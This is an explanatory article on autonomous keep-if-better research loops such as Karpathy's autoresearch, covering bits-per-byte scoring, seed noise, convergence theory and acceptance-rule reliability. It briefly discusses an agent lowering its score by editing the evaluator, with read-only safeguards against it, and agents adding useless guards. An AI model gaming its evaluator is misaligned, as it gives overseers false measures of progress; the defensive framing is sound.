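# Autonomous self-improvement loops in machine learning research, and how quickly they can drive a measured error to zero

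## How an agent improves research code by trial and measurement

In a keep-if-better loop, an AI agent repeatedly proposes a change to some code, runs the code, and keeps the change only if a score improves. The agent is usually a coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands by itself. When the code trains or tunes a machine learning model, the practice is commonly called autoresearch, after a small project that Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, released in March 2026. The score is typically an error, and much of the interest in these loops comes from how quickly that error falls without human supervision. People who want to use the result care about the error on cases the loop never saw. The two errors often fall together, but the measured error can fall while the error on unseen cases does not.

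### One pass through autoresearch

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) splits the work among three files. The first, `prepare.py`, downloads the training text, builds the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens, the word fragments a language model reads) and contains the evaluation code. Nobody edits it during a run. The second, `train.py`, contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and it is the only file the agent edits. The third, `program.md`, is a page of plain-English instructions that the human writes.

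The agent first runs the unmodified code to get a baseline. It then picks an idea, such as halving the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update of its weights), edits `train.py`, commits the edit to version control and launches training. Training stops after five minutes, and the evaluation code prints one score for the new model. If the score is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the commit and builds on it. Otherwise, or if the program crashes, the agent restores the previous version. In every case it logs the result and tries another idea. It can run about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. In one overnight run that VentureBeat reported, 126 experiments lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

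That number is validation bits per byte. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of one half, it pays one bit; at one quarter, two bits; at certainty, nothing. The evaluation code adds up these costs over a fixed stretch of text and divides by the text's length in bytes (in English, roughly one byte per letter). *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, a set of course notes on the project, gives the formula:

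$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i}{\ln 2 \cdot \sum_i b_i}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on token $i$ in natural-log units and $b_i$ is the token's length in bytes. The sums run over about 21 million tokens. A score of 1.0 means that the model gives each byte of the true text an average probability of one half, using the geometric mean. The overnight run above raised that probability from about 50.1% to 51.1%. Dividing by bytes makes the measure independent of vocabulary size, so different designs can be compared.

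Under the five-minute limit, a change that makes each training step faster can score as well as one that teaches the model more per step, because it leaves time for more steps. Karpathy notes the drawback that the loop finds the best model for one particular machine, and scores from different machines can't be compared.

### The parts of the loop

Other versions differ in detail, but the same six parts recur.

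| Part | Its job | In Karpathy's version |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Chooses the next change | A coding agent such as Claude or Codex, following `program.md` |
| Code editor | Writes the change into the code | The same agent, confined to `train.py` |
| Runner | Executes the changed code | A five-minute training run on one GPU |
| Evaluator | Turns the result into a score | The evaluation code in `prepare.py` |
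| Acceptance rule | Decides whether the change stays | Keep if bits per byte fell, otherwise revert |
| Memory | Records what the agent tried | The commit history and a results log |

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, write the loop down formally as a training pipeline, a proposer, an executor and an acceptance rule, with a history that the proposer can consult. In slightly simpler notation, let $c_t$ be the current code, $c'_t$ the code with the proposed change, and $J$ the measured error. Then

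$$c_{t+1} = \begin{cases} c'_t & \text{if } J(c'_t) < J(c_t) - \varepsilon \\ c_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a margin that an improvement has to exceed. In Karpathy's version the margin is effectively zero, so any drop counts. His instructions do add a preference for simple code, under which a tiny gain may not justify an ugly change.

The agent may rewrite the code under test and add to the memory. Everything else should stay fixed, especially the evaluator, because editing it would be a much easier way to lower the measured error than improving the code. Karpathy's repository relies largely on instructions to maintain this division, while other designs enforce more of it. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a setup where a protected program extracts the score from the training log and a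 script outside the editable code records the running time, so the code can't misreport how long it took. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which applies the loop to Quran recitation data, the scorecard, reference table and instructions are all read-only, and the researchers recorded a digital fingerprint of the data and evaluator before any run began. They also limited each experiment to one idea, which makes it possible to tell what effect each change had.

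### What the score measures

The loop scores each proposal on a fixed collection of examples called the evaluation set. The error on this set is the measured error, the only one the loop is designed to lower. The true error is the average error over all the cases the system is meant to handle. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it on a held-out set of examples that they keep away from the loop and use only to check its results.

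Suppose a program that classifies documents gets 40 wrong on an evaluation set of 200, a measured error of 20%. A proposed change lowers that to 30 wrong, or 15%, and the loop keeps it. On a held-out set of 10,000 documents, the old program gets 2,000 wrong and the new one 1,800, so the estimated true error fell from 20% to 18%. The change was a real improvement, but the loop measured a gain of five percentage points, which overstates the two-point gain on the held-out set by three points.

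A held-out set stops being held out once the agent can use its scores to choose changes. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) reports experiments on editing the weights of a small vision-language model, in which the larger runs used between 27% and 68% of their passes for holdout checks. The paper recommends that a human freeze the edit and then run the confirmation. The loop built by He and colleagues uses two tiers. One component reads an "audit" score every ten iterations and can undo changes in response, while no part of the loop reads the "blind" score. The audit sets also come from neighbouring tasks rather than from the same pool as the evaluation set. For example, a loop that tunes prompts on easy science questions is audited on harder science questions and on common-sense questions. This is a harder test than new documents of the same kind, so it will tend to make overstatement look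 larger.

Training is also partly random. A random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as a model's initial weights and the order in which it sees its data. The same code with another seed gives a somewhat different score, and the size of that variation is the run-to-run noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares rerunning an unchanged recipe to measuring an object twice to learn how precise the ruler is.

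In the document example, suppose five more runs of the improved program, with only the seed changed, get 29, 33, 30, 35 and 31 documents wrong. The standard deviation is about 2.4 documents. If the next proposal gets 28 wrong, it beats the recorded 30 by less than the noise, but an acceptance rule with no margin still keeps it. If the change doesn't lower the true error, it is a false keep. For example, *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports that a new random seed, which can't make a training recipe better, helped in one of Karpathy's sessions and failed to help in a later one.

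The size of the noise depends on the machine and the task. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured it for a port of autoresearch to an Apple Mac mini, using 26 five-minute runs, and found a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte. Of three changes to the recipe, one brought a gain about nine times that size and another about three times, so a single run would usually reveal either, but it would not reveal a gain of 0.005. The figure comes from one computer and shouldn't be applied to Karpathy's much faster hardware, but the problem isn't limited to small machines. The AI company Prime Intellect, which ran agents on a related contest in fast language-model training, also found improvement hard to distinguish from seed noise. *Who Moved the Frontier?* cites another study, with 693 runs of unchanged code, which estimated that testing each change with one seed would accept about one useless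 change in seven, even if gains had to exceed a set margin.

An agent can use more runs to avoid mistaking noise for improvement, though it then tests fewer ideas per night. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first runs a fixed baseline over several seeds to measure the noise, judges each proposal on one seed during the search, and reruns the best result on new seeds before accepting it.

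### The floor, and what zero means

Every task has a floor, the lowest error that any solution can reach. For language modelling the floor is above zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Imagine a source that emits the letters *a* and *b* by tossing a fair coin. A model that knows everything about the source still gives each letter a probability of one half, and pays one bit per byte forever. In general, if $p$ is the true distribution of the text and $q$ the model's, the expected loss splits into two terms:

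$$\mathbb{E}_p[-\log_2 q] = H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first term, the entropy $H(p)$, depends only on the text, so changing the code cannot reduce it. The second term is the model's excess error, which a loop can remove. It is never negative and reaches zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. The entropy sets the minimum total error and varies with the text. Karpathy advises people with small computers to switch to a collection of simple machine-written stories because it has "a lot less entropy". A five-minute training limit makes the minimum higher in practice, since no recipe can learn everything about a text in that time.

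For a language-modelling loss, "driven to zero" can only mean that the excess error, the loss above the entropy of the text, goes to zero. This is hard to verify because nobody knows the exact entropy of natural text. A curve that flattens out at 0.97 may have reached the lowest loss possible in five minutes of training, or the agent may have run out of ideas. The entropy floor applies only to the true error, so a program that had memorised the evaluation text could predict every byte of it with certainty and reach a measured loss of zero, while its true error stayed as high as before or got worse.

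An error count, by contrast, can reach zero if every case has one right answer and every label is correct. The same is true of a count of failed software tests. Simon Willison, who writes about programming with AI, describes an agent speeding up a twenty-year-old codebase that had to keep passing all 974 of its unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of behaviour) throughout. He argues that the effort would have been impossible without the tests.

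Labels are seldom all correct, though. If 2 of the 200 documents in the earlier example are mislabeled, a perfect classifier has a measured error of 1%, and a loop that reaches 0% has fitted the two mistakes. Even with correct labels, zero measured error on a finite set doesn't establish a true error of zero. A program that makes no errors on 300 fresh, randomly drawn cases could still have a true error of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. That bound doesn't apply if the cases are the ones the loop used to select the program.

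### Earlier automated machine learning

Programs that search for better training recipes are much older than coding agents. Hyperparameter search tries values for the settings that a person would otherwise fix before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). Neural architecture search tries arrangements of a network's layers. Both belong to automated machine learning, or AutoML, and already propose candidates, run them, score them and remember the results. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) explains that these methods work inside a search space that somebody defined in advance. A coding agent can try anything it can write as code. Some earlier work also evolved whole learning algorithms from elementary mathematical operations, but most AutoML searched a much narrower range of options.

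Critics soon accused Karpathy of rediscovering all this. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports the charge and Karpathy's answer that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because autoresearch has a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and uses the internet. In hopechong's Hacker News thread *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026), one commenter called the trend "reinventing hyper-parameter tuning". Karpathy conceded that without specific instructions the agent falls back on something like hyperparameter tuning, and said he had briefly considered the name "autotune". But when he told it to look for ideas in a public project on fast training, it also wrote new architecture code, some of which helped. Another commenter replied that a conventional search would have found most of the agent's actual changes faster.

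Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this on autoresearch itself in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*. They extracted 14 settings from the training script and ran each method three times, with different seeds and 24 hours of GPU time per run. The best classical method lowered the score from about 0.991 to 0.9768 on average. An agent free to edit the code reached 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of the time, and 0.9814 with a small open model. When the agent with the small model could change only the 14 settings, it reached 0.9904, worse than random search at 0.9873. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which a classical method ran the search and Opus 4.6 intervened in about 30% of the trials.

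The critics have a point, at least for this one task and the models of early 2026, because letting agents rewrite the program brought no gain over tuning 14 numbers. But a person first had to set sensible ranges for those numbers, and the agents in the test had no access to papers or the web. Karpathy counts that access among the advantages of his version. The case for code editing rests on how low the error can eventually go. Once a search over a fixed set of options finds the best one, it can't reduce the error further, and that error is often well above the lowest the task allows. An agent that can write new code has no such built-in limit, although it may still stop finding improvements.

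### Improving another model

In Karpathy's loop, as Kahn points out, the agent adjusts the training of a different and much smaller model. It does not modify itself, unlike the future research agents in the joke that opens Karpathy's README, which are on the 10,205th generation of a self-modifying program that no human understands. In the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, the smaller model has about 50 million parameters, and nothing it learns is passed back to the agent. The agent's weights stay the same from the first experiment to the hundredth, and only its log grows. Any speed-up within a run therefore has to come from a better starting point or a longer record of what failed, because the agent doesn't become more skilled at having ideas. In other systems the agent rewrites its own code, so one accepted change can affect the quality of the next proposal.

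## How fast such a loop can lower an error in theory

For now, we assume that every measurement is exact, so the measured error equals the true error and the loop never keeps a change that isn't a real improvement. The loop's speed then depends on how often proposals succeed and how much error each success removes. Whether the error gets close to zero depends mostly on how much those two numbers fall as the error shrinks.

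### A constant share of what is left

Let $E_0$ be the excess error at the start. Suppose each proposal succeeds with probability $p$, and each success removes a fraction $r$ of whatever excess error remains. An average trial then removes a fraction $pr$, so after $t$ trials the excess error, averaged over many runs, is

$$\bar{E}_t = E_0(1 - pr)^t$$

An agent that succeeds in one trial in five ($p = 0.2$) and removes 5% of the remaining error with each success ($r = 0.05$) removes 1% per trial on average. Solving $0.99^t = 0.01$ shows that cutting the average error a hundredfold takes about 458 trials, or 38 hours at 12 trials an hour. Each further tenfold cut takes another 229 trials, however small the error already is. Individual runs vary only modestly, since each needs 90 successes for a hundredfold cut, which take 450 trials on average with a standard deviation of about 42. An agent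 that succeeds in one trial in fifty but halves the error each time has the same average error after any number of trials, though its runs vary much more because each needs only seven successes for a hundredfold cut.

Mathematicians have proved this geometric pattern for some simple keep-if-better loops. *Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces* (2018) analyses a program that holds one point in a space of $n$ dimensions, proposes a random step and keeps it if the point ends up lower on a bowl-shaped surface. The program also adjusts the size of its steps based on how often they succeed. The expected number of trials to get within a distance $\epsilon$ of the bottom grows in proportion to $n \log(1/\epsilon)$. The error therefore falls geometrically, but a loop with ten times as many variables needs roughly ten times as many trials. The steps also need to shrink as the point gets closer to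 the bottom, because large random steps would nearly always overshoot.

Some theory also covers proposals that are not random steps, such as a coding agent's. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) models a search in which a proposal turns a solution of value $x$ into one of value $\mu x$ plus random noise, with no upper limit on the value. If $\mu$ is below 1, so that proposals tend to lose part of what earlier ones achieved, the best value after $n$ trials grows only as $\sqrt{\log n}$. It grows in proportion to $n$ if $\mu$ equals 1, and exponentially if $\mu$ is above 1.

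These results describe values, not errors, but they also apply to errors if the value is the number of times the error has halved. Linear growth in value then means that the error falls geometrically, and growth as $\sqrt{\log n}$ means that it falls more slowly than any power law. Even changes that are as likely to hurt as to help produce a geometric fall, provided they preserve what the parent solution had achieved and their typical size, measured in halvings, stays the same. The second condition is a strong one for research code, where the same agent may find it easy to halve a large error and very hard to halve a small one.

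### Reaching exactly zero

The geometric curve never reaches zero, because removing 1% of a positive number leaves a positive number. A real error can reach zero if it has a smallest possible nonzero value. In the earlier example of 200 documents, the number of mistakes is a whole number, and the last success reduces it from one to zero.

The theory of evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that mutate candidate solutions and keep the better ones, has a standard result for this case. Doerr, Johannsen and Winzen (2011), in *Multiplicative Drift Analysis*, consider an error that takes finitely many values, of which the smallest above zero is $s_{\min}$. Suppose that at every non-zero error $s$, the next step lowers the error by at least $d \cdot s$ in expectation. If the loop starts at $s_0$ and $T$ is the number of steps until the error first hits zero, then

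$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le \frac{1 + \ln(s_0/s_{\min})}{d}$$

The proof measures the error $s$ on a modified logarithmic scale, where its height is $1 + \ln(s/s_{\min})$. A step that removes some fraction of the error lowers the height by at least that fraction, so the height falls by at least $d$ per step on average. Dividing the starting height by $d$ gives the bound. The extra 1 covers the last jump, from $s_{\min}$ to zero, which would be infinitely long on an ordinary logarithmic scale. Reaching exactly zero requires a positive $s_{\min}$ for this argument to work, because the bound grows without limit as $s_{\min}$ shrinks towards zero.

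For 40 misclassified documents and $d = 0.01$, the expected time to zero is at most $(1 + \ln 40)/0.01$, or 469 trials, which take 39 hours at the usual rate. *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) gives a version that also limits the probability of a much longer run. Here, the loop has at least a 95% probability of reaching zero within 669 trials.

The theorem applies even to a loop that chooses its changes at random. Doerr, Johannsen and Winzen apply it to a program that starts with a random string of $n$ bits, flips each bit with probability $1/n$, and keeps the new string unless it contains more ones. The expected number of trials until no ones are left is at most $en(1 + \ln(n/2))$, or about 3,050 for 200 bits.

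The condition on $d$ is the demanding part, since it must hold at every error level. When one document is left, each proposal must still have at least a 1% chance of fixing it without breaking another. Lengler's *Drift Analysis* (2017) divides this kind of analysis into choosing a measure of progress, working out how much it changes in one step, and converting that change into a running time. The theorems cover only the conversion. Lengler notes that the other two parts often don't carry over from one problem to the next. For a coding agent editing a training script, the value of $d$ is an assumption.

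Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, face the same gap for language models that rewrite prompts. They assume that from any prompt still short of the best by more than a set tolerance, a batch of proposals has at least a probability $p$ of raising the score by some minimum amount. If $K$ such improvements would close the gap, then

$$T = \frac{2K + 8\ln(1/q)}{p}$$

batches are enough, except with probability $q$. Closing a gap of 30 percentage points to within 2, in gains of at least one point, gives $K = 28$. With $p = 0.2$ and 95% confidence, that takes at most 400 batches. Acharya and colleagues state that they cannot prove the assumption about the model and measured a proxy for it. Where it fails, the search stalls.

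### Errors that can be counted

With a list of failing cases, it's more natural to ask how hard each one is. If an attempt to fix case $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the loop needs $1/p_i$ attempts on average, and if it works through the cases one by one the total is

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \sum_i \frac{1}{p_i}$$

*General Drift Analysis with Tail Bounds* (2013) includes the general form, known as the fitness-level theorem. In the theorem, $p_i$ is a lower bound on the chance of leaving level $i$ for a better one, and the sum is an upper bound because the loop may skip levels.

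| Cases | Chance of a fix per attempt | Expected trials per case | Expected trials in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 | 200 |

If the loop takes the easy cases first, it clears nine of the ten in 45 trials, or under four hours. The last one takes another 200 trials, 82% of the total. After four hours the error would be down 90%, and an observer could easily expect the loop to finish soon. Doubling the agent's success rate on the hardest case saves 100 trials, compared with about 22 for doubling it on the nine easier cases. If each trial could fix any or all of the remaining cases, the total would still be between 200 and 245 trials. If a case has $p_i = 0$, such as a mislabeled document whose label no sensible rule would reproduce, the expected time is infinite.

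When all cases are equally hard, the count falls much as it does in the geometric model. Suppose each trial fixes one of the $s$ remaining documents with probability $0.01s$. Going from 40 to zero then takes $100 \times (1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{40})$, or 428 trials on average, just under the drift theorem's upper bound of 469.

When some cases are much harder than others, the average error can fall more slowly than exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined language models that made many independent attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems. If a single attempt at problem $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1 - p_i)^k$, which falls exponentially as $k$ grows. The measured failure rates on individual problems followed this curve. But the failure rate averaged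 over all problems fell only as a power of $k$, because a small fraction of the problems had an extremely low $p_i$ and came to account for nearly all the remaining failures. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average falls as $k^{-b}$ exactly when the density of success probabilities near zero behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is $1/(k+1)$, so reaching 1% takes 99 attempts and reaching 0.1% takes 999.

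Their attempts were independent, unlike the proposals in a loop, but the same arithmetic applies to a list of bugs. If the list is finite, the power law can't hold forever, because eventually only the hardest bug is left.

### Diminishing returns

In the geometric model, progress slows in proportion to the error. If it slows more than that, the error follows

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -cE^{1+a}, \qquad E(t) = E_0\left(1 + a\,c\,E_0^{\,a}\,t\right)^{-1/a}$$

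with $a > 0$. After many trials the error falls as $t^{-1/a}$, a power of time. It gets as small as anyone likes but never reaches zero, and the larger $a$ is, the longer each further cut takes. As $a$ approaches 0, the curve turns back into the geometric one.

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) derives such an equation from a keep-if-better process to explain why the costs of products such as solar cells and transistors tend to fall as power laws. In the simplest case, each attempt draws a new cost at random between 0 and 1, and the designer keeps it if it is lower. At a current cost of $x$, the chance of success is $x$, and a success halves the cost on average, so each success takes about twice as long to find as the last. The expected cost after $t$ attempts is exactly $1/(1+t)$, which corresponds to $a = 1$.

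McNerney and colleagues then linked the parts of the design, so that changing one part also gives others new random costs, and the designer keeps the change only if their combined cost falls. If each change affects three parts (and single parts are as easy to improve as before), cost is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of attempts. Doubling the attempts then cuts the cost by about 20%, and cutting it a hundredfold takes a million times as many attempts. Training code has similar links, such as the one between batch size and learning rate. An agent that understands the links can coordinate changes to both, which random draws can't, so the model's exponent (one third in this example) is probably too pessimistic.

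If progress starts at 1% per trial, as in the geometric example, and the loop runs 12 trials an hour, a hundredfold cut in the error takes 9,900 trials, or 34 days, with $a = 1$. With $a = 3$, it takes 33 million trials, or over 300 years.

A smallest step changes the conclusion about zero here as well. *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (2019) proves a bound for any expected fall $h(s)$ that does not decrease as the error $s$ grows:

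$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le \frac{s_{\min}}{h(s_{\min})} + \int_{s_{\min}}^{s_0} \frac{ds}{h(s)}$$

For the 40 documents with $a = 1$ and the same starting speed, this comes to 7,900 trials, or about 27 days. The last document takes 4,000 of those trials.

### Telling the curves apart

| Model | Trials to a tenth of the error | Trials to a hundredth | Exact zero | Gaps between successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
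| Geometric, $pr = 0.01$ | 229 | 458 | Only with a smallest step | Stay the same on average |
| Countable, the ten cases above | 45 | 245, which is zero | Yes, if every $p_i > 0$ | Depend on the cases, longest for the hardest |
| Power law, $a = 1$, same starting speed | 900 | 9,900 | Only with a smallest step | Grow in proportion to the trials so far |

The usual way to tell a geometric fall from a power law is to plot the excess error, which is the error minus its floor. A geometric fall gives a straight line when only the error axis is logarithmic, and a power law eventually gives one when both axes are. This test requires knowing the floor. On a short run, a geometric fall towards a high floor looks much like a power law falling towards a lower one.

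*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* fitted curves to the results of a long run in which two agents designed models to detect collisions in dashcam video. Over the 3,003 experiments after the last bug fix, a power law fitted the running best score better than a logarithm, and much better than an exponential, on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The exponent was 0.11, so halving the remaining gap would take about 545 times as many experiments.

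The paper itself gives a reason for caution. A best-so-far curve never falls, so it resembles a smooth law whatever the results are. When the same results were shuffled, a power law still explained 81% of the variance on average, compared with 93% for the real order, and it fit about one shuffle in twenty as well as it fit the real run. Neighbouring points on such a curve are also mostly copies of each other, so a criterion that treats them as separate observations overstates how certain we can be about which law fits best.

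It would be more informative to log every trial, including failures, and estimate $p$ and $r$ separately at each level of error. If both stay constant, the error falls geometrically. If $r$ stays constant while $p$ drops in proportion to the error, then $a = 1$. Several runs from the same starting code would show how much the results depend on luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) already provides evidence against a constant $p$. In one of its prompt-rewriting experiments, every first rewrite helped but only 15% of later ones did, although on another task the share rose.

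### The convergence proof in AutoResearch-RL

*AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) offers a proof specific to autoresearch. It extends Karpathy's loop by also training the agent, through reinforcement learning, on the results of its own experiments, and states that the best score "provably converges to the minimum achievable" in the reachable configuration space.

The theorem assumes that each experiment is an independent draw from a distribution of scores, with a probability of at least some fixed $p_{\min} > 0$ of beating the current best. According to the proof sketch, the best score must converge because it never rises and can't go below zero. That is true, but it doesn't show that the score converges to the lowest possible value. A loop that starts at 1.00 and lowers its score by 0.01, then 0.005, then 0.0025 and so on will keep improving forever but never get below 0.98,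 even if 0.90 is possible.

The assumptions also conflict with each other. *Extremes and Records* (2019) explains that when draws are independent and come from one continuous distribution, the $n$-th draw is the best so far with probability $1/n$. The chance of improvement therefore falls towards zero, and no fixed $p_{\min}$ exists. The conclusion can still hold for a different reason, because if every draw has some fixed chance of landing within a given distance of the minimum, one eventually will. But that argument applies to random guessing, and an agent that edits its best code and learns from its history isn't guessing at random. Independent draws would give about six records in 198 experiments, while *Autoresearch on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Belio, 2026) reports a run of that length that kept 29 changes.

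The reachable minimum is the best score among programs that this agent has some chance of writing, trained for five minutes on this GPU with this data. This may be well above the lowest error possible on the task. The theorem does not cover better methods that the agent has no chance of coming up with.

For speed, Jain and colleagues give a separate bound. To be within $\epsilon$ of the reachable minimum, except with probability $\delta$, the loop needs at most

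$$T = \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1 - p_{\min}(\epsilon))}$$

experiments, where $p_{\min}(\epsilon)$ is the chance that a proposal lands that close. At 95% confidence this is 298 experiments if the chance is 1%, and about 30,000 if it is 0.01%. The paper doesn't estimate the chance, so the formula gives no actual rate. It also leaves open how the chance shrinks with $\epsilon$, which is what separates a geometric fall from a power law.

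Their measurements are more useful here than the theorem. The best score was 2.681 bits per byte after 101 experiments, 2.661 after 205, 2.634 after 618 and 2.608 after 2,147. A geometric curve through the first three points would level off at about 2.63, which is above the fourth score. A power law through the same points predicts 2.609 for the fourth. Four points from one system are weak evidence, but they favour diminishing returns over a constant rate.

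### From trials to hours

All these results are measured in trials. Each trial takes the time of the run plus the time the agent spends reading the result and writing the next change. Karpathy's figure of 12 trials an hour includes only the five-minute run. SkyPilot, an open-source project for running jobs on cloud computers, puts the overhead at about a minute, which gives 10 an hour. Belio's 198 experiments took 24 hours, or about 8 an hour. The 458 trials in the geometric example would take 38 hours at Karpathy's rate, 46 at SkyPilot's and 56 at Belio's.

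Stopping bad runs early helps somewhat. Jain and colleagues forecast each run's training curve during the run and stopped 54% of the runs early, on average after 38% of their allotted time. With these figures, their formula gives about 1.5 times as many experiments per hour, but they report 1.35 times as many.

Parallel machines help more. SkyPilot gave an agent 16 GPUs, and the agent ran about 90 experiments an hour, nine times the rate on one GPU. SkyPilot also reports that the agent reached the same score in 8 hours instead of 72, but the 72-hour figure comes from a simulation, not from running an agent on one GPU.

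In theory, parallel trials reduce the error less than the same number of sequential trials, because they can't build on each other. If $k$ proposals start from the same code, at least one succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.2$ and 16 proposals, this probability is 97%, so a round removes about 5% of the error if the loop keeps only the best proposal. Sixteen trials in sequence would have removed 15%. Running 16 machines in parallel therefore makes the loop about five times faster than running one, and a thousand machines would hardly improve on that. An agent can do better by merging several successful changes from one round, if their gains add up.

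Parallel trials help most when success is rare. For the hardest of the ten cases, with $p = 0.005$, 16 parallel attempts cut the expected wait from 200 rounds to 13, nearly a sixteenfold reduction. *Adaptive Population Models for Offspring Populations and Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* (2011) studies a scheme that doubles the number of parallel proposals after each failed round. This limits the expected wait to at most $\log_2(1/p) + 2$ rounds, or about 10 for this case, and at most doubles the total number of trials. So with enough machines, money is the main limit on fixing the hardest cases of a countable error, except for those the agent has no chance of fixing.

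The speed of the evaluator largely determines how long a loop takes. If a test suite returns a score in five seconds and the agent needs a minute between runs, 458 trials take a little over 8 hours, and a faster evaluator would barely help because the agent accounts for most of that time. If each trial is a training run that takes a day, the same 458 trials take 15 months.

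## How reliable each part of the loop has to be

The speeds worked out so far assume that the loop never keeps a change that makes things worse, but real agents, tests and acceptance rules all make mistakes. How reliable each part has to be depends on whether a later part catches its mistakes.

### Chains, checks and retries

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then $p^n$. For a 100-step task, that chance is 37% if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and 90% if each succeeds 99.9% of the time.

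Suppose a dependable check follows each step, and the agent retries until the step passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a step takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so a chain of $n$ steps takes $n/p$ attempts and always ends correctly. At a 99% success rate, 100 steps take about 101 attempts on average. An agent that succeeds only one time in ten needs about 1,000, but without checks it would complete the chain correctly only about once in $10^{100}$ tries. This is why a keep-if-better loop can succeed with a proposer that usually fails, although the failures make it slower and more expensive.

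Checking also takes compute. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that if a check takes $c$ times as much compute as an attempt, the expected total is $n(1+c)/p$ times the compute of one attempt. In autoresearch, the check takes more compute than the attempt because it is a full training run.

The same paper covers checks that sometimes err. If a check passes correct steps with probability $s$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, the share of accepted steps that are wrong is

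$$\frac{(1-p)f}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

If a proposed step is correct with probability $p = 0.9$, and a check accepts correct steps with probability $s = 0.95$ and wrong ones with probability $f = 0.1$, then about 1.2% of accepted steps are wrong and a 100-step chain succeeds 31% of the time. Requiring two independent checks to agree raises the success rate to 88% and takes about 1.2 attempts per step. With $p = 0.1$ and a single check, 49% of accepted steps are wrong, so a proposer that usually fails needs a much better check to reach the same accuracy.

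A loop that edits code tolerates mistakes better than this chain, because an accepted bad change raises the error without ending the run, and later changes can lower it again. But the loop restores only the code. If each trial has a 1% chance of damaging something the loop never restores, such as the evaluator or the data, the chance of no such damage in 100 trials is again 37%. This is a good reason to make those files read-only, even if the agent is careful.

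### The condition for progress

Let $q$ be the share of proposals that would lower the true error, by $g$ on average, and suppose that the rest would raise it, by $h$ on average. The acceptance rule keeps a helpful proposal with probability $s$ and a harmful one with probability $f$. A trial then lowers the error by $g$ with probability $qs$, raises it by $h$ with probability $(1-q)f$, and otherwise leaves the code as it was. The expected progress per trial is

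$$qsg - (1-q)fh$$

which is positive exactly when

$$\frac{s}{f} > \frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{h}{g}$$

The left side measures how well the acceptance rule separates good changes from bad ones, and the right side is how much separation the proposals require.

Suppose $q = 0.1$, $s = 0.8$ and $g = h = 1$. If the rule rejects 95% of harmful changes ($f = 0.05$), 1,000 trials produce 80 helpful keeps and 45 harmful ones. Progress is $+0.035$ per trial, and 64% of the keeps are real improvements. If the rule rejects only 90% ($f = 0.10$), the same number of trials produces 80 helpful keeps and 90 harmful ones. Progress is then $-0.01$ per trial, so the true error slowly rises. The log wouldn't show the difference, because every kept change scored better than the one before it, and all 170 keeps in the second case would be listed as improvements.

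The loop breaks even when a fraction $h/(g+h)$ of the changes it keeps are real improvements, where $g$ is the average gain and $h$ is the average harm. This fraction is one half when the average gain and harm are equal, and two thirds when the average harm is twice the average gain.

The required separation also grows as good ideas run out. With $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$, the loop makes progress only while $q$, the share of proposals that help, is above 5.9%. If $q$ falls below that, because the easy changes are gone or the agent gets worse at predicting what will help, the loop starts to damage the code, and running it longer does more damage. The operator then has to tighten the acceptance rule or stop the loop.

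Changes with no effect add nothing to either term, but they can accumulate. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) studies agents that add protections against failures that never happened. In a simulated loop that could only add code, these useless guards stayed permanently. The score alone would give no reason to remove one, since removing it does not change the score. A rule that credited a guard only if the agent cited a real failure it prevented accepted all 60 real fixes and none of the 60 useless guards. Karpathy's instruction to prefer simple code also helps limit this accumulation, but it depends on the agent's judgement.

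### How well real acceptance rules separate good from bad

The values of $s$ and $f$ depend on the size of a change's effect relative to the noise in the score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the standard error of the difference between two versions as $\sqrt{v/n}$ for $n$ test items. In its prompt-rewriting runs, $v$ ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2, so the standard error on 200 items is 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points. Picking the best of several noisy scores adds an upward bias to this error.

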